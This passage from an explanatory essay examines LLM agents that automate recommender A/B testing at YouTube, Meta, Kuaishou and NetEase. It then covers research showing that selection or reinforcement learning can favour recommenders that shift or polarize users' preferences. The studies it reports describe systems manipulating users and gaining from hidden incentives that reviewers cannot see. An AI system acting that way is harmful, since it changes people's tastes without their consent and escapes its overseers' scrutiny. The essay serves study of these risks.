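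These tuners treated the platform and its users together as a black box. Like any A/B test, they showed what worked but not why. Engineers still knew what had changed, because the tuners could alter only a short list of numbers that the engineers had chosen.

### YouTube's self-evolving system

The agents Wang and colleagues built for YouTube can rewrite the code that defines a ranking model. The team describes the task as two nested searches:

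θ*(Φ) = arg min_θ L(D; θ, Φ)

Φ* = arg max_Φ M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

The first line describes the inner loop, or training. Training adjusts the numbers inside the neural network, θ, to minimize the loss L (a measure of prediction error) on the logs D, while the configuration Φ (training algorithm, architecture and reward formula) stays fixed. The second line describes the outer loop, which looks for the configuration whose trained model gives the best north star metrics, M, when real users get it. G stands for costs, such as the cost of training, and C for the limit on them.

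M does not appear in the first line, so training improves the north star metrics only as far as the configuration directs it towards them. Human researchers used to run the outer loop, but Wang and colleagues gave most of it to two agents based on Google's Gemini models.

The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, schedule training and score the results. Its work is split into three roles because a single agent given the whole codebase began to produce false information once its input reached about 400,000 tokens (word fragments). One role changes the training algorithm and another changes the network's architecture. Each typically edits about ten lines of a roughly thousand-line model definition, and both use the loss to score their changes.

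The third role changes the reward, so it can't use the loss to compare rewards. A reward based only on clicks is easier to predict than one that also includes satisfaction, so it would give a lower loss without being better. This role instead searches user logs for patterns, such as whether videos that people share also get more watch time. It then scores new rewards by measures such as how well the model's predictions match actual long watches.

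Once a day, the online agent ranks all the candidates, sends the best ones to live tests and ends tests of those that have fallen down the ranking. Its prompt lists the north star metrics and the guardrails. The results go into a shared journal of every configuration tried. Both agents read it before making new proposals, so users' responses to one version can influence which versions the agents propose next. In an offline comparison of agents choosing training algorithms, the one without this history did worst, even though it used the same Gemini model as the best one.

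The table shows the main results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The last row comes from a different part of YouTube.

| Change | Effect on YouTube-wide metric | Effect on metric for that part of the site |
|---|---|---|
| New training algorithm | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Gated network layer | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refinement of that layer | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
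| New reward formula | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Retuned reward settings | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |
| New network design | +0.08% (0.04 to 0.13) | +1.10% (0.98 to 1.22) |

On average, the agents' improvements were somewhat better than a typical manual launch, beating 64 per cent of those from the previous six months on the YouTube-wide metric and 73 per cent on the local one. The refined layer raised the local metric but produced no detectable gain for YouTube as a whole, so it may have drawn activity from elsewhere on the site.

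The bigger difference is in volume, with the agents running about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten under the manual process. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months. Engineers had tried for several months, without success, to find reward settings that improved both metrics. The online agent found a set of four in two weeks using only live tests.

Of these changes, the new reward formula matters most for how the system treats users. The old formula was (A + B) × C. The agent multiplied it by a new factor, based on a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site, which scales the credit for everything the old formula counts. This changed what the ranking model is trained to favor, and the agent made the change because it raised the north star metrics. People still choose those metrics, so Wang and colleagues overstate a little when they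 write that the ability to change the formula allows the agent to "redefine the business logic of success". The published version of the factor leaves out its inputs, so outsiders can't tell what counts as active engagement.

### Agents at Meta and Kuaishou

CORAL, Meta's agent, changes settings instead of code. On one video service, it divides a fixed retrieval budget among the sources that supply candidates. Every three days it checks how often each source's videos lead to engaged views, reviews its last three cycles and proposes a new split. An ordinary optimization program adjusts the proposal if it would exceed the budget, and the new settings then go live.

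Azhar and colleagues tested three rounds on this service. The first barely helped, and in the second the agent moved too much budget and gained nothing. The third raised viewing sessions by 0.16 per cent and watch time by 0.15 per cent at no extra serving cost. When the agent set separate budgets for different groups of users, sessions rose by 0.23 per cent among new users with little history. On another service, it chose how much computing to use for each group and saved millions of dollars a year without a significant change in engagement.

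Three days is less than half the full week that Kohavi and Longbotham recommend for a test. CORAL also estimates the effect of its last change by comparing the periods before and after it, and uses an A/B test where one is available. Without an A/B test, the usual weekend change in user behavior could look like an effect of the agent's decision.

Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, describe a Kuaishou system that can propose new recommendation strategies as well as settings. It breaks past experiments into separate strategies, each stored with its context and outcome, and retrieves those that suit a new request. After each live test, it scores the version by a formula:

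U = Σ wⱼΔyⱼ − λ Σ wₖ max(0, −Δyₖ)

The first sum adds up the changes in the core metrics, each weighted by importance and adjusted for confidence in the result. The second adds up any falls in the guardrail metrics, and λ sets their weight. A rise in a guardrail metric adds nothing to the total. The agent then adjusts the strategy or, if progress has stalled, looks for a different one.

In a test on short-video shopping, the agent's fifth strategy raised the value of goods sold by 4.83 per cent (2.38 to 7.27). Experts had reached 2.68 per cent (−0.22 to 5.58) after ten attempts. The agent took 8 days and the experts 14. The intervals overlap, and each of the agent's rounds lasted only a day or two, so the agent's speed is better established than the size of its advantage. All four guardrail metrics rose slightly, but none significantly.

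The other metrics leave it unclear how the agent's strategy won. Orders rose by 1.05 per cent with the agent's version, which wasn't significant, and by a significant 2.25 per cent with the experts'. If the sales and order figures cover the same purchases, the average order value rose by about 3.7 per cent under the agent's strategy. Shoppers may have found better products, or the system may have steered them towards more expensive ones, and the formula scores both outcomes the same.

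### What automation changes

Companies have kept different decisions for people:

| System | What agents may change | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, Wang and colleagues | Training algorithm, network architecture, reward | Supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics |
| Meta, Azhar and colleagues | Retrieval budgets and computing per user group, within set ranges | Set the objective and budget, and supervise the running system |
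| Kuaishou, Jiang and colleagues | Recommendation strategies and their settings | Block system-level risks before a test, without judging benefits |
| NetEase, Zhang and colleagues | Designated model and configuration code | Choose what goes to a live test and approve launches |

Azhar and colleagues expect automated guardrails to replace CORAL's supervisors step by step as confidence in the system grows.

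Testing more versions also produces more false winners, unless companies require stronger evidence. At Bing's success rate of 15 per cent, about 15 per cent of winning versions have no real effect. If only 3 per cent of an agent's ideas were real improvements, the same calculation would give 24 real winners and 24 false ones in every 1,000 tests. The rate for agents isn't known. *AgentX* reports that 374 ideas led to 10 launchable changes in three weeks, but these figures don't give the rate because some ideas fail checks before they reach a live test.

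Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in their system, which completed 1,586 offline evaluations. If an edit improves the offline score by more than a set threshold in a single run, the system keeps it and builds later edits on top. They call the danger a "KEEP ratchet" because a lucky result becomes part of the baseline, and the record then looks like steady progress. A threshold of 0.001 would be slightly smaller than the spread of the middle half of all results. The system's option to adjust the threshold for random variation between runs was switched off. Zhang and colleagues can't say how many of the edits it kept were real improvements.

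Engineers at NetEase still catch some of these errors, because they choose what to test live. Eight of the nine launches that followed raised the total time people spent on content by 1.0 to 1.7 per cent. But the company's records don't fully connect the offline edits to the versions it launched, so an engineer who wanted to know why a version had won might be unable to trace which edits went into it.

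Agents leave more written reasoning than a Gaussian process does. YouTube's offline agent has to explain why each change might be useful, and CORAL gives a reason for every adjustment. But the agents write these explanations before the test, and a version can win for a different reason.

AgentX has a stricter rule for its offline research on models. Each proposal must state how the change is supposed to work and what the training logs should show if it does. In one case, a new gate in the network slightly improved predictions, but AgentX did not count the gain because the logs showed that the gate had stayed almost shut throughout training. A one-line correction opened the gate and produced an improvement about seven times as large. An engineer in a hurry might well have accepted the first result, so automation can make explanations of what happened inside a model more rigorous.

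AgentX requires less detail about what happened among users. When a live test fails, it records a cause, such as a worse result on a guardrail metric. When a version wins, it records the size of the effect, the state of the guardrail metrics, the statistical method, the dates and any caveats.

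## How selection can favour versions that change their users

If some proposed versions happen to shift people's tastes in a profitable direction, they will do slightly better in live tests, and companies will launch slightly more of them. Engineers and agents will then build the next versions on top of those. Small computer experiments from 2020 show that selection can have this effect on a learning system. How much of it happens on real platforms is harder to establish.

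### Changing the users to fit the model

A model that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning more about its users, or by making recommendations that change those users so their clicks are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes in a system's input data that its own outputs cause.

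Such a shift can be welcome. People install collision alarms because a good one makes drivers avoid the crashes it predicts. But the makers of a news recommender presumably want it to get better at predicting what readers like, not to change readers' tastes so that they are easier to predict, and its accuracy score rises either way.

A recommender can shift its data by changing the mix of its users. An outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates, so its average reader changes even though no individual does. A recommender can also cause a preference shift by changing what its existing users want. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, people who have seen a false news story once are more likely to believe it when they see it again, and are presumably more interested in similar stories.

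Whether a version that changes the mix of users wins an A/B test depends partly on which users the company counts. Suppose half of a platform's users watch 90 minutes a day and the other half watch 30, for an average of 60. A new version drives away two-fifths of the lighter users. The average among the remaining users rises to 67.5 minutes, but the average among everyone assigned to the new version falls to 54. A company that looked only at active users might launch this version.

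Counting everyone doesn't fully solve the problem, because users also join and leave after the test. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a platform where new people arrive at a constant rate and are more likely to leave if their recommendations are poor. In one example, a new algorithm makes recommendations much better for a group the platform serves badly and slightly worse for a group it serves well. A short test would show average quality up by about 1.9 per cent and departures down by about 3.1 per cent. After a launch, the number of users would grow for two periods, then decline and settle about 3.5 per cent below where it started. The loss takes longer to appear because well-served users rarely leave in any one period, but it outweighs the gain because there are more of them. No one's tastes change in this model. The test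 misleads because it measures the new algorithm on the mix of users that built up under the old one.

### Incentives that exist but stay hidden

People often say that a recommender "has an incentive" to manipulate its users, which Krueger and colleagues split into three claims. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is revealed to a learning process if that process, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. A hidden incentive is one that is present but not revealed.

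For example, if some types of reader are easier to predict than others, any news recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive away the readers who are harder to predict. A model trained on one recommendation at a time won't learn to do this, because its training doesn't connect today's article with who visits next week. X's predictor has this limit, since it learns what people do when they see a post or soon after. But a process that compares whole models over a longer period does get data on who visits later, and that data may expose the incentive. Even then, the process may not favour models that drive readers away, perhaps because the effect is too hard to learn or because other improvements raise the score more.

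Engineers who rely on a model being short-sighted therefore depend on the whole training procedure, including any step that selects among trained models. Changing that procedure can reveal an incentive even if the score stays the same.

Hiding the incentive to change people's tastes doesn't prevent a recommender from changing them by accident. Krueger and colleagues still think hiding it is often better than rewarding a system for keeping preferences fixed. People also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a good argument, and a system rewarded for preventing change would work against that.

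### Adding selection to short-sighted learners

To see whether selection could reveal hidden incentives, the team used population-based training, which trains many copies of a model at once. After a set number of training steps, called the interval, it scores every copy and replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. It then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, and training continues. Training each copy is the inner loop, and selecting among copies is the outer loop.

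The team tried this on two problems simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They called these "unit tests", after the small checks programmers run on pieces of code.

In one test, the model repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and is scored on its squared error. The best guess for both is zero. But if its guess for one number is above 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero in the next round. Raising a guess from 0 to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes the other number's entire variance from the error in the next round. If that variance is larger than 0.25, a deliberately bad guess lowers the total error over two rounds. A model that only reduces its current error should keep guessing zero, and so pass the test.

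The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. It earns the following rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The team set the learners to maximize only their current reward, so the learners should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure here because the learner gives up reward now to improve its situation later. A recommender would do something similar if it showed people articles they didn't yet like in order to change what they would click on next month.

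Without the outer loop, the learners almost always passed both tests. With population-based training they often failed, especially in large populations (the sizes tested were 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and with short intervals. The reward was the same as before, and the outer loop scored each learner only on the last step of the interval. But a learner that had been cooperating reached that step in a better situation, so it was more likely to be copied.

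Some populations failed even with an interval of one step, when the outer loop's horizon was no longer than the inner loop's. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was acting on a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so cooperators tend to score well even though cooperating lowers the current reward. In separate tests of the two explanations, an outer loop that used a standard reinforcement learning method to maximize total reward over the interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs with no outer loop, although it needed a special starting condition to do so.

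An ordinary A/B test creates the same kind of correlation. People stay in one arm throughout, so on the tenth day each version is shown to people it has been influencing for the previous nine.

The team also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to whichever competitor arrives next. This reduced failures to near the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

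### A simulated news feed

The same paper then tried selection on a toy news feed with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each reader type has a loyalty score that determines how often those readers visit and a set of interests that determines what they click on. A small neural network predicts what the current reader will click on and chooses the top article. After each visit, that reader type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article. Its interest in that type of article also rises slightly, and the simulation rescales its interests. Both shifts are built into the simulation, and the experiment tests whether selection adds to them.

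The team trained 20 recommenders side by side, with and without selection, and repeated the comparison in 20 trials. Every ten steps, the outer loop replaced the recommenders that predicted clicks least accurately with copies of the most accurate ones. It made no random changes to settings, so any difference came from the copying alone.

Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also sped up changes in the mix of readers and in their interests, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of one type of reader.

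In this simulation, a recommender that learns faster might cause faster drift anyway, so Krueger and colleagues compared drift at equal accuracy. With selection, there was more drift above 60 per cent accuracy and less at low accuracy. They conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. That's a reasonable reading, but accuracy is an imperfect measure of a recommender's strength here, because an audience of one type is easier to predict. Some of the accuracy above 60 per cent may result from the drift.

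The results also required that the types of reader start out roughly equal in number and that the mix of readers change faster than their interests. There's no particular reason to think a real platform meets the second condition.

In the feed, context swapping had no noticeable effect on drift when the team used selection, and it mainly hampered learning when they didn't. This is probably because each copy of the feed develops a different audience, so a recommender that moves between copies repeatedly has to adjust to readers who need different predictions.

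Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the feed experiment since, either with a larger recommender or with real people. Later work has mostly discussed the argument without testing it. For example, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that repeatedly training and tuning models with short-term goals "might exert optimization pressure towards long-term manipulative strategies", but supports the claim by citing earlier work. The experimental evidence for this mechanism is therefore still limited to a few small simulations.

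### From the simulation to an A/B test

A company's series of A/B tests is its outer loop. *Bridging Systems* (2023) describes recommenders as a stack of optimization processes, in which A/B tests help companies make choices whose effect on a metric is hard to predict. A worked example shows how such a test can favour a version that changes users' tastes.

Suppose that people spend 60 minutes a day on a platform and that two versions of its recommender serve their current tastes equally well. With the steady version, use stays at 60 minutes. The other version gradually shifts people's tastes, and their use grows by 0.05 minutes (three seconds) each day. On day n, the taste-shifting version leads by 0.05 × (n − 1) minutes, so its average lead over an n-day test is half that. The table gives this average lead as a percentage of 60 minutes. The last column uses the same sample-size formula as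 before, with the same assumption about how much watch time varies.

| Length of test | Average lead of the taste-shifting version | Users needed in each arm to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.04% | 92 million |
| 7 days | 0.25% | 2.6 million |
| 14 days | 0.54% | 545,000 |
| 28 days | 1.13% | 126,000 |

On almost any platform, a two-day test would miss the effect, but a large platform could easily detect it in two weeks. Analysts would see a significant gain in watch time and, if the guardrail metrics stayed within their limits, would probably recommend a launch.

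A third version might serve existing tastes better and raise use by 0.3 per cent from the first day onward. This version would beat the taste-shifting version in any test of up to eight days and lose to it in any test of nine days or more. Longer tests help analysts to discount effects that fade, but they also record larger gains for versions that change their users.

The lead would disappear if the platform randomly reassigned people to a version every day. On any day, both groups would have had the same average number of previous days with the taste-shifting version, so their tastes would have moved equally far on average. Use would still grow by about 0.025 minutes a day in both groups, but this growth would no longer appear as a difference between the versions. This is context swapping with people in place of simulated environments. Companies usually keep each person on the same version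 instead.

The example assumes that people whose tastes have shifted use the platform more whichever version they get. If they instead come to want something that only the taste-shifting version supplies, that version will keep some of its lead even if users are reassigned daily. The example also assumes that the test arms don't influence each other through shared training data or contact between users, and that the company judges the versions mainly by watch time.

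Steady growth is probably the least realistic assumption. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to stop their tastes from drifting. It also points to hedonic adaptation, the psychological account that people return to their original opinions after a temporary change. If use stopped growing after the sixth day, the average lead over two weeks would be 0.33 per cent instead of 0.54, and the taste-shifting version would still narrowly beat the one that better serves existing tastes. If people drifted back to their old tastes within the two weeks, the taste-shifting version could well lose.

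### How far the comparison holds

The most obvious weakness is that Krueger and colleagues built the drift into their feed, as they say themselves. Their experiment shows what selection can do when recommendations change people at a given rate, but not whether real recommendations change people, or by how much.

The outer loop also had more control than it does in most companies' tests. Population-based training copies trained networks, so if a network has learned to make choices that shift its users, its copies do the same. Krueger and colleagues note that Bayesian optimization, which Facebook used to tune its ranking, gives the outer loop less control because it can affect what a network learns only by changing settings. This weakens the analogy for a change such as a new YouTube training algorithm, which works through a newly trained model. The difference matters less for a value model,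 whose weights directly determine which posts people see. Choosing between sets of weights therefore means choosing between ways of treating users, with no further learning needed.

Selection also requires candidates that differ in how they affect users' tastes. Rohde (2024), in *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice*, points out that engineers usually find a new system to test by optimizing a loose proxy for performance. When they check a candidate on recorded data, they are using the behaviour of people it has never influenced, so they can neither favour nor reject it for how it would change people. A live test is the first stage where that effect could count.

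Companies have also had fewer rounds of selection than the simulation. The feed experiment selected among 20 recommenders every ten steps, while a company typically compares a few versions for a week or more. The established version may also have an advantage, as Zheng and Zhao argue.

Agents are increasing the number of rounds of testing. More frequent selection made failure more likely in the unit tests, but faster testing may not make platforms more likely to select for changed tastes. The benefit of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma arrives one step later, so even a short interval can capture it. People's tastes probably take longer to change. Kuaishou's A/B Agent runs rounds of a day or two, so it selects more often, but each round captures little of any slow effect. Many parallel tests that each last several weeks would be more worrying.

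Another objection is that the effect is too small to matter. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) questioned the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that algorithms that maximize clicks change people to make them more predictable. zdgroff argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any benefit would be lost in noise and much smaller than the gains from showing people what they already like to click on.

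This is probably right about which effect is larger, but selection can act on the smaller effect too. Suppose a platform's proposals vary in their immediate effect on watch time with a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points, and in their effect through changed tastes with a standard deviation of 0.03. Measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.04. If all three are independent and normally distributed around zero, each contributes to the winners' measured gains in proportion to its variance. Immediate effects would then account for 80 per cent of the measured gain, measurement error for 13 per cent and changed tastes for 7 per cent. Measurement error adds nothing after launch, so changed tastes would account for about a twelfth of the real gain. If 200 launches raised watch time by 12.7 per cent, roughly one percentage point would come from people whose tastes had changed. These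 standard deviations are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. If the standard deviation for changed tastes were 0.003 instead of 0.03, their contribution would be about a hundred times smaller.

A commenter in the same discussion, reallyeli, pointed out that extreme political content gets clicks immediately, so a system that maximizes clicks would show it even if it had no effect on anyone's views. People might then become more extreme as a side effect. To tell whether the change in their views helped a version get selected, one would have to ask whether it would have won if those views had stayed fixed. In the worked example, the taste-shifting version would have lost, because it has no other advantage. A real version could easily win on its immediate effects and also change its users. The result for users would be much the same, but the difference matters to a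 company trying to prevent it, because daily reassignment would remove the advantage of a version that wins by changing its users but not of one that wins on its immediate effects.

Finally, people review many launches, whereas nobody supervised the simulated selection. Platforms do intervene when they can see a problem. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that companies have had to deliberately rank angry posts and clickbait lower. But while reviewers can recognize clickbait by looking at it, they can't see a slight change in users' taste that way. The change would be even harder to notice if it built up over dozens of launches, each with a small and apparently welcome gain in watch time.

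### Training one component on long-term rewards

So far, the model inside the system has been short-sighted, and only the selection process has had data on later effects. Some companies, such as YouTube, now train the model itself on long-term results. Reinforcement learning can train a component to maximize the total reward over a whole series of recommendations. An incentive to change users can then be revealed to that component without any outer loop. (This depends on how far ahead the reward counts. Krueger and colleagues used reinforcement learning for their short-sighted learners too.)

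Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "user tampering" to mean a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions through its suggestions as part of maximizing long-term engagement. They argue that a recommendation affects a person's interests, which affect later clicks, and those clicks are the recommender's reward. If a recommender can increase its total reward by changing people's interests, training can lead it to do so.

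They distinguish between tampering that a system could learn and tampering that it exploits. A system exploits tampering if the same training, in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences, would have led it to make a different recommendation in at least one situation. This definition formalises reallyeli's question. Researchers can answer it in a simulation by switching off the effect on preferences and training the system again, but a company can't switch off that effect in its users.

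Kasirzadeh and Evans's own simulation has a recommender choose 30 political articles in a row for each person, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earn one point per click. There are five types of user. A "strong left" user, for instance, starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the others. Some research has found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization, so whenever left-wing users see a right-wing article, the simulation raises their chance of clicking on left-wing articles, to a maximum of 0.75. The same applies in reverse to right-wing users.

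Showing a strong left user a first right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks, so a recommender that maximised only the next click, with accurate data on the user's tastes, would never do it. Over 30 articles, however, showing some right-wing articles first can get more clicks. If each opposing article multiplies the chance of clicking on agreeable ones by 1.1 (the exact size is assumed for this example), seven are enough to raise that chance from 0.4 to its maximum. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would then get about 18 clicks on average, compared with 12 for 30 left-wing articles.

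The recommender learned a strategy of this kind through Q-learning. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the series testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It mostly showed right-wing articles in the second quarter, despite getting few clicks, and then switched to left-wing ones for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whose preferences the rule didn't affect, mainly got the articles they already preferred. The three phases also appeared with types of user that weren't included in training.

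Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation is highly abstract, and they suggest that future work use more sources, longer series and more realistic users. They assume the polarizing effect, just as drift was assumed in the news feed. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, went further and deliberately rewarded agents for changing simulated users' beliefs. This is a different danger, because someone has to choose that reward.

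Training on immediate results reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated both kinds of recommender. Reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted recommender did so to a lesser degree. The paper also showed that a model can learn to predict such shifts from past behaviour. Companies have a respectable reason to prefer long-term rewards, since one of the original motives for adopting them was to reduce clickbait, but these rewards also allow a model to score higher by changing its users.

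If a component tampers with users, engineers can look for the cause in its reward and in how far ahead it counts reward. When selection among short-sighted versions changes users instead, that change isn't in any component's training objective. An A/B test might not help much in either case. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation included a crude recommender that chose the first ten articles at random and then stuck with the source that had got the best response. It polarized people only by chance but earned about as many clicks as the recommender that polarized them systematically, so an A/B test judged on clicks would have given a company little reason to prefer either one.

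## Telling a changed user from a better-served one

Suppose a video platform tests a new version of its feed, and after a month the people who have it spend 5 per cent more time on cooking videos than the people on the old version. The test is large enough to rule out chance. The table lists five possible explanations and, for each, what the company would see if it then put everyone back on the old version.

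| Explanation | In this example | Once everyone has the old version again |
|---|---|---|
| Better service: the feed meets wants people already had | They always liked cooking videos, and the new version finds better ones | The difference disappears |
| Changed taste: people want or enjoy different things because of what they saw | They enjoy cooking videos they would once have skipped | They still choose cooking videos more often |
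| Habit: a cue such as boredom sets off use without a fresh decision | They open the app every evening, and it often shows them cooking | They still open the app more often, but are no keener on cooking once there |
| Different mix: some users leave, which moves the average of the rest | People who dislike cooking have given up on the app | The remaining groups still differ, though no individual has changed |
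| Gaming: people act on the feed in order to steer it | They let cooking videos play because they think this keeps politics away | They carry on, at least for a while |

When everyone in an A/B test is switched to the same version, any difference between the groups that came from better service disappears immediately, so a difference that remains suggests the users themselves have changed. Google's engineers used this idea to build a method for studying adverts rather than videos.

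### Giving both groups the same version

People who keep seeing poor adverts learn to ignore them, and people who see good ones become readier to click. Google calls these effects ads blindness and ads sightedness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how they measured both on Google's search page:

1. In a pre-period, both groups get the old version, which checks that they behave alike to begin with.
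2. In the test itself, one group gets the new version, usually for about three months. Each user, identified by a browser cookie, stays in the same group throughout.
3. In a post-period, both groups get the old version again. The system now treats them identically, so any remaining difference comes from what the earlier treatment did to them. This is user learning.

Watching whether the gap between the groups widens during the test is an unreliable way to measure users' learning, because the immediate effect of a new version also changes with the season and with other launches. Even small changes can hide the learning, and the team found it "basically impossible" to correct for them with a statistical model.

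The post-period gives no results until the test is over, so the team added another group, drawn afresh each day from people who otherwise get the old version. On any given day, this group and the long-term test group both see the new version, but only the long-term group has months of experience with it. The difference in their behavior shows what users have learned while the test is still running. Reassigning everyone daily would hide any lead a version gains by shifting users' tastes, but Google reassigned only one group and used it to measure that kind of lead.

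The engineers followed ten changes to the number of adverts and how the system ranked them. In each case, people's readiness to click drifted and then levelled off, roughly along the curve

L(t) = L∞ × (1 − e^(−λt))

where L∞ is the eventual change, t is time and λ is a learning rate that all ten changes shared. Suppose half of the eventual change happens within 30 days. A two-week test would then record, averaged over its length, only about 15 per cent of it. After 90 days, 87.5 per cent would have happened.

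A short test overstates the revenue from showing more adverts if users later become less willing to click on them. If a search engine shows 10 per cent more adverts and people click on each one as readily as before, clicks rise by 10 per cent. A 9.1 per cent fall in clicks per advert cancels that gain. In 2011 Google changed its advert auction to account for the long-term effect of showing an advert, which gave more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and its team reports that both users and the business benefited.

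*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) traces the learning to the quality of the adverts people had previously seen or clicked, measured by the adverts' relevance and the pages they led to. This helps answer the objection that the measured learning might be an artefact of which cookies last long enough to be counted, since it's hard to see why such an artefact would follow advert quality. The team used these results to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements, so that ordinary tests could account for learning. However, they had few studies to fit the predictions to, and found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict than those of changes to the adverts.

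Google had a business reason to act because the learning was costing it money. A company could use the same method to find that its feed had changed people's tastes in a way that raised revenue, but it would then have no business reason to reverse the change.

A post-period is also harder to interpret on a recommender system that uses each person's history. After a month of extra cooking videos, the test group has more cooking in its records, so the old version will show that group more cooking than it shows the control group. A company could avoid this by showing both groups the same videos for a few days, or by basing recommendations only on their histories from before the test. Even then, any remaining difference could reflect a changed taste, a habit or an attempt to game the recommender, because the method measures behaviour, not the reasons for it.

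### Running the test for longer

A company can also run a long-term holdout, keeping a small random group of users on the old version for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. If the group misses a series of launches, comparing it with everyone else measures the launches' combined effect, so the company doesn't have to add up 200 estimates inflated by the winner's curse. On the earlier assumption about how much watch time varies, about 1,000 users in each group would be enough to detect a total gain of 12.7 per cent. Detecting a 1 per cent gain from changed tastes would take about 160,000 users in each group, as well as a post-period to separate that gain from the rest.

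An experiment's result can reverse over time. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a Microsoft paper, points out that worse search results make people search more at first and then abandon the search engine. Bing's users would presumably have done the same if it had launched its buggy version.

The same thing happened on a recommender system when Pinterest removed the diversity step from its home feed. Saves rose on the first day, but the rise had reversed by the second week and sessions became shorter, according to Pinterest engineers He, He and colleagues (2026) in *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed*.

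The engineers give two reasons why a less varied feed is harmful. People find repetitive images less engaging and are less likely to come back. Their clicks and saves also become less varied, and the models that learn from them then recommend an even narrower range. If people were only bored, they should recover soon after the variety returned, whereas the effect of less varied clicks and saves would take longer to correct. A post-period could help distinguish these explanations, but He and colleagues don't report one. Their result is good evidence that the first day's gain was misleading, but it does little to show that anyone's tastes had changed.

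Engineers at Instagram expected the same pattern on theoretical grounds. Meta's *Instagram diversified notifications* (2020) compares a system that reinforces current tastes to a Pólya urn, in which every ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, so that early draws have a lasting influence. They expected such a system to engage people heavily at first but bore them later, without broadening their tastes. A system like an urn that tends towards equal numbers of each colour would preserve variety but offer little immediate engagement. This is only an analogy, but it suggests why a company might choose the wrong version if it stopped a test too soon.

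### When dissatisfied users leave

The longer a test runs, the more people leave during it, and the people who stay may differ between the groups. On the platform described earlier, driving away some of the lighter users raised the average from 60 minutes a day to 67.5. The company could check its records and see that the remaining users also averaged 67.5 minutes before the test, so they had not started watching more overall. A post-period alone would not reveal this, because the remaining users in the two groups would still differ after everyone got the same version.

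Ma's model of users joining and leaving shows how long the error can last. In the earlier example, the total number of users stays above its starting level until the seventh period. Ma suggests treating a month as one period for a service with monthly billing. A company could therefore run the test on such a service for half a year and still see more users than before, even though it will end up with fewer.

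The model produces this result only when the poorly served group gains proportionally far more than the well-served group loses. In the example, recommendations improve by 75 per cent for the poorly served group and worsen by 6.25 per cent for the well-served one. From Ma's starting point, the proportional gain has to be more than nine times the proportional loss. The slowest reversals do the least harm. In one of Ma's cases, the number of users takes 69 periods to fall below where it began, but by the model's formula it ends up only 0.04 per cent lower. The dangerous cases are in between, where the loss is large enough to matter but too slow to show up during a test. Ma suggests that companies separate users by how likely they are to leave and forecast each group's eventual size.

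### More engagement and less welfare with the same tastes

Engagement can also rise while users become worse off, even if nobody leaves and nobody's preferences change. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party where a guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of crisps. A host who concludes that the guest wants more will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone takes it away.

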